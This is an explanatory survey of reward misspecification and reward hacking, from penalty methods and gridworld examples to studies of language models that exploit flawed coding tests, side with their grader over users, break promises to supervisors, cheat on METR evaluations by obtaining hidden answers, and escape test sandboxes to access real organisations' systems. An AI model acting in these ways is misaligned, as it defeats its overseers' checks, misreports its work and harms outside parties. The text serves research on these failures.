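Developers of language models already use a related penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns from people's choices between answers and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. The logarithm keeps the penalty mild for answers that were once extremely rare. In the example, going from k = 4 to k = 8 increases the KL divergence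 by a factor of about 20 and √χ² by a factor of about 160.

The usual penalty also compares actions one at a time. This makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but small changes can add up over many decisions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision can leave a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each situation, using a second neural network to estimate this.

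They tried the penalties in five settings. In each case below, a higher number is better, and the numbers are medians over five training runs:

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
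| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxies without a penalty gave worse results than the base policy every time, but adding the χ² penalty made the results better than the base policy's every time. The benefit varied widely, from most of what training on the intended reward would achieve for insulin to only about a ninth for lockdowns.

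These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the strength of each one that did best on the intended reward. Designers who rely on a proxy often can't measure the intended reward freely enough to choose the strength this way. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the χ² penalty did well over a wider range of strengths, which is more useful to a designer who has to guess the strength.

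### What the theorems assume and what designers have

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot optimises its proxy completely, but real training runs end early and often settle on a mediocre policy. Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows every random policy, and a neural network can't represent all of them. Both limits make training safer in practice than the theory suggests, but only while optimisation is weak. A better algorithm or a longer run may remove this safety even if the reward stays the same.

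The remedies depend on information that designers usually lack. Early stopping requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the intended objective, and regularisation requires their correlation. Estimating either takes some direct judgement of the intended reward, perhaps from an expert who scores a sample of behaviour. If the designer sets the limit on the angle too low, the stopping rule may in the worst case be no safer than unrestrained optimisation. Setting it too high is safe but gives up some reward. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the proxy improves more and more slowly during training. If it does not, the rule may stop at a worse point than necessary, but it still avoids the fall in intended reward.

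Laidlaw and colleagues' formula applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does. A language model gives nearly every string of words some tiny probability, so it meets this condition in theory. A robot that discovers a new way of walking may not. In some cases, the formula also can't guarantee any improvement even though a better policy exists by both the proxy and the intended reward, so a designer who followed it strictly would keep the base policy.

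### Experiments with stronger optimisers

Two studies from 2022 tested whether stronger optimisation of a wrong reward does more harm. Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote faulty rewards by hand for several simulated tasks, including the traffic, lockdown and insulin problems above. The lockdown proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions, and the insulin proxy prioritised saving money. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of Pan's nine cases. Pan's team found that more capable programs often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower intended reward than less capable ones. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, quotes this finding.

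In some of their runs, both rewards rose together before the intended reward suddenly collapsed. The nonsense answers show one way this can happen. Their share grows exponentially but starts so small that it barely affects average quality until k is above 4. Someone extrapolating from the first three rows of that table would expect quality to stay near 1.

Leo Gao and colleagues studied learned rewards, using one reward model as the gold standard in place of human opinion to avoid paying people for every judgement. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the imitations. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and the decline was gentler when the imitation was a larger model or had more training data. A better reward model therefore reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it.

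Laidlaw and colleagues' results support the basic finding of both teams. Unrestrained optimisation did worse than the base policy in all three tasks taken from Pan's team and in a chatbot experiment modelled on Gao's. But the same faulty rewards produced improvements when penalties kept training near familiar behaviour, so whether a wrong reward does harm also depends on how the optimiser is allowed to search. Laidlaw's team varied the penalties but not the programs' capability, so their experiments don't retest the claim that more capable programs do worse.

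In the chatbot experiment, the researchers did not train on the supposedly intended reward because they found that enough optimisation could hack that reward too. The larger reward model was itself a proxy for human opinion. Such experiments measure how far one model's scores drift from another's, and people might notice a decline before or after the gold-standard scores fall.

Gans reaches a similar conclusion about learned rewards. Training on human feedback improves results when the objective is stable and matches true quality, but it can amplify any mismatch between the learned reward and true quality. He adds that concentrating a model on one fixed balance of aims makes it less useful to people with other aims, even if the reward was right for the people who supplied it.

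### When an imperfect reward is good enough

Many imperfect rewards work well, including the racing drone's reward for progress through the gates. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, four out of five runs showed no fall in true reward.

The theory is consistent with this in several situations, one of which is when the proxy includes what matters most. If the pupil's parents valued drills three times as much, they would want 3√a + √b. The best split would be 90% drills, worth 3.16, and a program that optimised the exam mark completely would deliver 3.00, compared with 2.24 at the starting split of 20% drills. Because the proxy is incomplete, the intended value still falls between 90% and 100% drills, but that would not be a reason to reject the program.

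Limits on side effects also help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot leaves unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, any gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in intended value. The tutor can't use this method because the lesson is already full, so more time on drills means less time on explanation. It is also hard to make a robot preserve many things that nobody has specified.

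Optimising a proxy can also improve the intended value for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy have this effect if it contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. They assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this allows it to raise an attribute in the proxy. For a robot that might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

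The tutor starts with drills taking up 0.2 of the lesson. At that point an extra minute of drills is worth twice as much as one of explanation, so the exam mark is a good reward. When drills take up half of the lesson, the two are worth the same. A parent who looked in regularly could switch the reward to explanation whenever drills went past half, and the pupil would stay close to the best split even though the program never had a complete reward. This works only if the program changes the lessons slowly enough for the parent to react, and doesn't interfere when the parent changes the reward.

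## Unexpected behaviour in trained systems and how to trace its cause

A wrong reward is only one reason a trained system may do something its designers didn't want. Training may not have found the best policy, the simulator may have differed from the real world, or the system may have learned a rule that earned the reward in training but fails elsewhere. These faults need different fixes, and designers often can't tell from the behaviour alone which one is present.

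### One edited reward, two causes

In *Q-Learning Lab*, a teaching tool, Jueng (2026) describes a case small enough to work out exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the opposite corner, eight steps away. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step before that and 10 for falling into either of two pits. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the attempt. Students can edit the rewards, and the lesson plan asks them to change the reward for a pit from −10 to +5. When Jueng did this with ten separately trained agents, all ten learned to head for a pit.

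This looks like reward hacking, and Jueng admits to having read it that way at first. But the best policy under the edited reward still goes to the goal. The discount rate γ is 0.95 and the nearest pit is four steps away, so if the pit is worth P points, the two routes have these values:

pit: −0.1(1 + γ + γ²) + γ³P

goal: −0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) + 10γ⁷ = 6.38

With P at 5, the pit route is worth only 4.00. The agents failed because they hardly explored. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move in each square, and they usually took the move with the highest estimate. The pit is close to the start and ends the attempt, so the agents kept falling in before they could learn what the goal was worth.

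Raising the pit to +20 produces the same behaviour for a different reason:

| Pit reward | Value of pit route | Value of goal route | Best policy | Agents that sought a pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | 10 of 10 |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | 10 of 10 |

The two routes are equally good when P is 7.774. Above that value, an agent that seeks the pit is correctly maximising a misspecified reward. Without discounting, the threshold would be 9.6, so for a pit worth 8 or 9 points, the choice of γ alone makes the pit the better destination.

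Q-learning finds the best policy in a small grid like this one if it tries every move in every square often enough and gradually shrinks its updates. More exploration would eventually fix the failure with the pit at +5, but at +20 it would make agents more likely to choose the pit. Restoring the original penalty works in both cases. The edit to +5 left the best policy unchanged, but it still contributed to the failure because agents that explored too little could settle for the pit's reward.

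### When nobody can compute the best policy

Jueng could calculate the best policy because the grid has only 25 squares. Nobody can do this for a humanoid robot or a language model, but designers can make a weaker comparison by performing or scripting the intended behaviour and scoring it with the same reward. If the intended behaviour scores lower than what the trained system does, the reward is at fault. If it scores higher, training fell short, but this doesn't prove that the reward is sound, because a better optimiser might find a third behaviour that scores higher than both.

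A high score can also come from a mistake in the simulator. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. To check for this, designers can run the same policy in a different simulator or on a real machine. If the robot no longer slides, the simulator's physics produced the score, and a reward for forward movement might be adequate on a real floor. For the scratching robot that pressed dangerously hard on a simulated patient, designers would also need to check that the simulated force was realistic.

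Krakovna and colleagues argue that such failures matter outside simulators because they come from false assumptions that designers may not know they have made. For example, the designers of a system that directs real traffic might unknowingly assume that the routing software has no bugs. The same kind of fault would then appear on real roads.

The hardest fault to see is a goal that generalised wrongly. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but the agent learned to run to the right. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so both behaviours earned the same reward. The reward was correct and the agent optimised it well. More training on the same levels could not have helped, because nothing in them distinguished the two goals. The researchers could tell the goals apart only by moving the coin, and when they did, the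 agent often ran straight past it.

### The boat and the block

The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the standard example of a misspecified reward. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

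OpenAI states that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, so the intended behaviour earns less under the written reward than what the agent did. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with human players, which doesn't identify the fault because people play to win the race and may ignore some of the targets. Krakovna and colleagues class the points for targets as badly designed shaping, because those points changed which policy was best. If each target had counted only once, the boat would have had no reason to stay in the lagoon, but the reward would still have needed a term for finishing.

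DeepMind's block-stacking example is harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block, and the arm turned the block over instead of stacking it.

The original paper, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gives a more complicated reward. A simulated arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one brick and stack it on another. At each step it received a reward for the stage it had reached:

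| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingertips in position around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

In the fullest version, the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached the second. The team reasoned that the first brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But while they were designing the reward, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm could get the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

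Whether flipping was the best policy depends on the rest of the reward. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm on lifting alone. In that task a flipped brick would earn as much as a lifted one, so the reward would be at fault. In the full task, with the values in the table, a flipped brick earns 0.25 per step and a stacked one earns 1. Stacking would still be the best policy, and the arm would have learned a worse one, as Jueng's agents did with the pit at +5. The paper's description fits either task.

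In a clearer failure from the same project, some agents picked up the first brick but never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward shortly before gaining the stacking reward. Holding the brick for all 150 steps earns at most 37.5 points, at 0.25 per step, while stacking it by the halfway point earns about 75 for the remaining steps alone. The agents had therefore got stuck on a policy that was poor under the written reward.

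Popov and colleagues improved exploration without changing the reward. They started some practice attempts partway through the task, in positions taken from the runs of an already successful controller. The arm then learned to stack from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise. It had learned nothing from this reward when every attempt began with both bricks on the table. The reward also has no grasping term that could be measured wrongly. The approach needs a controller or a person that can already do the task.

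### Language models on a small grid

Language models can get stuck in the same way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted older safety puzzles into text. Each puzzle has a written reward and a hidden score that measures what its designers wanted. In one puzzle, a boat should go round a track but receives its reward for moving onto arrow tiles. The prompts included the grid and the available moves but no explanation of the objective.

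OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from Alibaba, completed laps:

| Model | Written reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

The back-and-forth movement that Çağatan and Zhao call reward hacking is better described as poor optimisation, because the model that did laps also earned more of the written reward. Their tomato-watering puzzle is a more convincing case of a bad reward. GPT-5-mini earned a written reward of 13.26 on it and a hidden score of 3.41. The maximum is about 55 for the written reward but only 15 for the hidden score, so a model that just watered the tomatoes would fall far short of the highest written reward.

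Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the written rewards. The rewards went up, but the hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell. They also attribute this to weak exploration. A language model starts out competent enough to earn some reward immediately, and training reinforces whatever earned it before the model has tried anything better. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a training adjustment that favours varied actions solved the problem. So designers who correctly diagnose an exploration failure may still not know how to fix it.

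Good scores can also be misleading. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.27, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that triggers the interruption for an object to collect.

### Training on tests that can be fooled

Developers train language models to write software by running each program against automatic tests and rewarding a pass, which is a proxy for a program that works. If the tests or the software around them are flawed, a model may earn the reward without solving the problem.

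In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to exploit such flaws. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe its design and repeat it with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The experiment has three stages:

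1. Tell the model about the flaws, either in its prompt or by training it beforehand on invented articles and blog posts that describe them.
2. Train it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that contain the flaws.
3. Test it in unrelated situations, for example to see whether it would frame a colleague or interfere with a monitoring system.

Anthropic found that models that had learned to exploit flaws in how they were rewarded also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to behave that way.

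Anthropic's models and training software are not public, so Golechha and colleagues wanted to know whether the result holds elsewhere. They used four models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. Passing the tests earned 4 points and laying out the reasoning in the right format earned 1. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks with the flaws removed. These are some of the results for models that learned to exploit the flaws:

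| Model | Source of information about the flaws | Misaligned behaviour, average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

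A single test accounts for most of these averages. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the test for framing a colleague contributes almost 11 of the 12.8 points. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when trained without the flaws, so exploiting them may not explain its whole score. The increase for Olmo 32B after documents was statistically significant.

By contrast, neither GPT-OSS model learned to exploit the flaws from the documents alone. In a version that gave the models both the documents and the prompt, the larger one did learn to exploit the flaws, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell.

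Golechha and colleagues also tested the models after training them on the documents but before any reinforcement learning. Two of the four had already become more misaligned, whereas Anthropic had seen no such effect. Training on documents about cheating may therefore cause part of the misalignment that seems to come from cheating itself. The replication shows that Anthropic's finding extends beyond its own models, but also that exploiting a flawed test doesn't reliably lead to wider misbehaviour.

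Anthropic ran a related experiment in August 2026. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, the company trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes that gave undeserved rewards, and the model learned to exploit them. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it also did more serious things, such as leaving an isolated area and trying to obtain credentials. Exame stresses that Anthropic built the experiment to study this kind of behaviour under controlled conditions.

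In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately trained models in environments that rewarded cheating, and in the November study and its replication they also told the models how to cheat. The results are evidence about what a model may learn if its training rewards cheating, but they don't show how often ordinary training does so.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

When a grader rewards good programs, a model that scores well may have learned to write them, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The two look identical in this case, like running right and fetching the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, try to tell them apart. They define reward-seeking as the extent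 to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is one possible reason for the behaviour called reward hacking.

The researchers can't move a coin, so they change what the model believes:

1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which claim that the grader prefers one coding style and that somebody else, such as users, prefers the opposite.
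2. Train a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and record how often each uses the style.
4. Compare the two rates.

The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model has no other reason to prefer either. The documents must describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

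Højmark and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is how often the model uses the style when the grader supposedly prefers it, and p₂ is how often it uses the style when the other party supposedly prefers it. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because the chance of not using the style falls from 11% to 1%.

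To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please. For the model trained to please users, it failed on three of the four sets of tasks, where the result leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute the failure to that model's training. The model initially favoured the grader, and they note that training did move it towards users.

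They then examined four stages of the reinforcement learning run that produced o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without any safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later models had merely become better at absorbing documents, because that should have affected their choices in every conflict.

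The most striking result concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Log-odds difference |
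|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The documents about completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, while those about honest graders made it much more honest. OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted honesty in the 87% case and completion in the 9% case, so the model acted against the company's stated wishes both times. A second task, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, produced similar results.

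The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they exploited flaws in the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 for another open model, Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned these flaws, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than how to exploit them.

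Redwood trained these two models to cheat, and Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs in every model they tested. The o3 run is more informative about ordinary development, because OpenAI did it to improve the model's abilities. But it is a single run, and companies usually add safety training before a release. The tasks were mostly short, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that doesn't rely on implanted beliefs. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

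If these results hold more widely, correcting the reward isn't always enough. Under a perfect reward, a model that follows its grader scores as well as one that pursues the intended goal, so training doesn't correct it. The two models behave differently only when the grader is wrong or absent.

### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes it hard to find out what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out.

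METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software for running agents. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers.

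Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 70% if it counts as success. A time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so the choice can move it a long way. For GPT-5.6 Sol it made this difference:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
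|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But the rule may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the same tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts where it cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

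METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. The rate of cheating is also uncertain, because METR can count only the cheating it detects, and the wording of a task and the surrounding instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

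### Incidents during evaluations

METR used its score to measure GPT-5.6 Sol after training, not as a reward during training, so the model can't have learned to cheat from the points it earned in the evaluation. The tendency must have come from earlier training or from the way the tasks were set up. A better scoring rule would improve the measurement without changing the model.

The same distinction applies to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. This would fit reward-seeking, in which a model learns during training to attend to graders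 and keeps doing so when no reward is at stake. But investigators have to infer a motive from what agents write and do, and they can't tell from a plausible motive what training produced it.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its own incidents. It reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). One cause that was easy to establish was a misconfigured third-party test environment, which gave the models internet access they weren't supposed to have (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic had also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

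These facts explain how the models could get out but not why they acted as they did. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that one contributing problem, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common in its newer models, and it offers some evidence that changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training caused the decline. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution.

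## Validating a policy after it has been optimised

A test added after an incident can catch the same behaviour again, but it does little about faults nobody has seen yet. Besides stopping training early or penalising unfamiliar behaviour, researchers have tried to reduce such faults by changing how a program interprets its reward, or by stating some requirements separately from the reward. These methods can improve the policy before it reaches the final check, but each depends on the designer getting something right.

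### The written reward as evidence

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where it can. She designs the reward with only lawns and dirt paths in mind. If the robot later comes to a strip of lava and follows the reward literally, it will drive into the lava because the reward contains no penalty for it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a candidate reward w is the true one:

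P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- w and w̃ are lists of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The designer wrote w̃.
- φ̃ holds the average feature totals when the robot optimises w̃ in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward.
- β says how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing rewards.
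- Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over every reward the designer could have written, where φ is the behaviour each one would have produced.
- P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward.

In a small example, the robot can reach its target on the training map by crossing six squares of dirt or three of grass. Dirt costs 1 point per square. The engineer has written a cost of 3 for grass and nothing for lava. Let the robot consider four candidates equally likely at first, suppose the engineer could have written any of them, and set β to 1. If the robot always takes the best route, the formula gives these probabilities:

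| Candidate for the true reward | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3, lava 0 (as written) | −6 | −9 | 47.6% |
| Grass −3, lava −8 | −6 | −9 | 47.6% |
| Grass −1, lava 0 | −6 | −3 | 2.4% |
| Grass −1, lava −8 | −6 | −3 | 2.4% |

The written reward is strong evidence about grass, because the robot would have taken the other route if grass had a lower cost. The map has no lava, so both values for lava produce the same behaviour and remain equally likely.

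On a new map, the robot can cross four squares of dirt and one of lava, or go round the lava on ten squares of dirt. Under the written reward, the lava route scores −4 and the detour −10, so the lava route is better. Averaging over the four candidate rewards lowers the lava route's score to −8, which is still better than the detour's −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. In that case the lava route scores −12, and the robot takes the detour.

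The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings per square, and the engineer's reward came from samples of the familiar terrains. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. The cautious robot did worse when the readings first passed through a classifier that could output only "dirt", "grass" or "target". In another version, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

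Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a serious drawback of the method, which is that a robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates, and it requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards.

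The experiments simulated the designer, so they don't show whether the central assumption fits real designers. The assumption is only roughly true of the experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty, since 17% of their final rewards failed even in the easiest layout. The robot must also be given the environment the designer had in mind and the other rewards she might have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, treats the set of possible written rewards as known.

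### Taking a requirement out of the sum

The taxi company that wanted to keep its chance of a crash at or below 1% a day could not express this limit in a single reward. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps it separate:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, C(π) is the expected total of a second quantity, such as crashes, and d is the limit. A common method maximises

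J(π) − λ[C(π) − d]

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. It raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare.

A limit on C(π), unlike an ordinary penalty, doesn't require anyone to choose λ. The company's plan A carried 100 passengers with a 1% chance of a crash, and plan B carried 120 with a 2% chance. With a fixed penalty, λ must exceed 20 passengers per percentage point for plan A to score higher. If a plan could carry 150 passengers at 2%, λ would have to exceed 50, but the limit would still be 1%. However, C(π) is an average, so a policy can meet the limit and still do badly on some days.

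*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tries a simplified version of the idea. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can vacuum up a patch and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, which can hardly distinguish the two methods. Over 20 random layouts, a scripted robot that hid the dirt averaged a final sensor score of 24.0, and one that delivered it to the bin averaged 23.9.

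Osei trained one program on the sensor score, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. A second program also lost 2 points each time it covered a patch, and 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. Their final policies did as follows:

| | Sensor score alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

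In this world, a patch that no longer looks dirty must have been delivered, covered or picked up and never delivered. If each of the last two outcomes has a cost of 1, then in every run

rise in sensor score = patches delivered + total cost

Capping the total cost at K would therefore guarantee that the number of deliveries was at least the rise in the sensor score minus K, which is a stronger guarantee than a good average. However, Osei tested a fixed λ of 2 rather than a cap. This is again a weighted sum, with λ large enough that hiding dirt, which gains 1 point, results in a net loss.

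The reported figures also contain two inconsistencies. The second policy had a total cost of 1 and covered nothing, so it must have ended its run carrying a patch, but Osei says it abandoned none. Both policies reached a score of 23 on the same map, but Osei's check of the formula lists a rise of 2 for one and 3 for the other.

The two programs differed in more than the penalty. The second trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of cleaning without cheating. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's performance slipped back towards that of the first program, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough. Osei could write an exact cost only because the ways to cheat were known in advance. In a real house, a robot might push dirt under the sofa, and neither the sensor nor the penalty would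 register it.

### Training on the tests

Engineers often find it easier to say what a finished design must achieve than to score every moment of its behaviour. Yu, Wu and Ke's *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* lets the designer supply only tests, each applied to a whole run. A pass-fail test returns 1 if the run meets a requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An indicative test returns a number that helps the program improve.

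One task is to make a simulated two-legged walker run. The cosine of its torso's angle should be at least 0.9, its torso should stay higher than 1.2, and its speed should reach 8, with height and speed in the simulator's units. Each quantity has one test of each kind, so nobody has to decide how to weigh height against speed.

The learning algorithm still needs something to maximise, so the program builds a return by comparing pairs of runs:

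1. If both runs pass every pass-fail test, it treats them as equal.
2. Otherwise it prefers the run that passes more of these tests.
3. If the numbers are equal, it looks for a test that only one of the runs passes, starting with the test that past runs have failed most often.
4. If the runs are still tied, it compares their indicative results, starting with the quantity that training has improved least.

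A neural network learns to give the preferred run a higher return. A second network then divides that return into rewards for individual steps, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on.

Yu and colleagues support the design with a theorem. It assumes that, under some measure of distance between runs, a run never has a lower return than one further from the set of runs that pass every pass-fail test. Optimising the return with a maximum-entropy algorithm, which also rewards varied behaviour, then can't move the policy further from one that always passes. This is because such an algorithm reweights runs exponentially by their return, as in the earlier example of the nonsense answers, so runs closer to passing gain probability at the expense of the others.

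The theorem's condition is hard to meet, because nobody knows the distance from a run to a set of successful runs that the program hasn't found yet. The four rules are a substitute, and they can be wrong. A walker that stands still passes two of the three tests. One that runs at 7.9 with its torso upright but at a height of 1.19 passes only one, so the rules rank it below the walker that stands still. Most designers would say the runner was closer to success.

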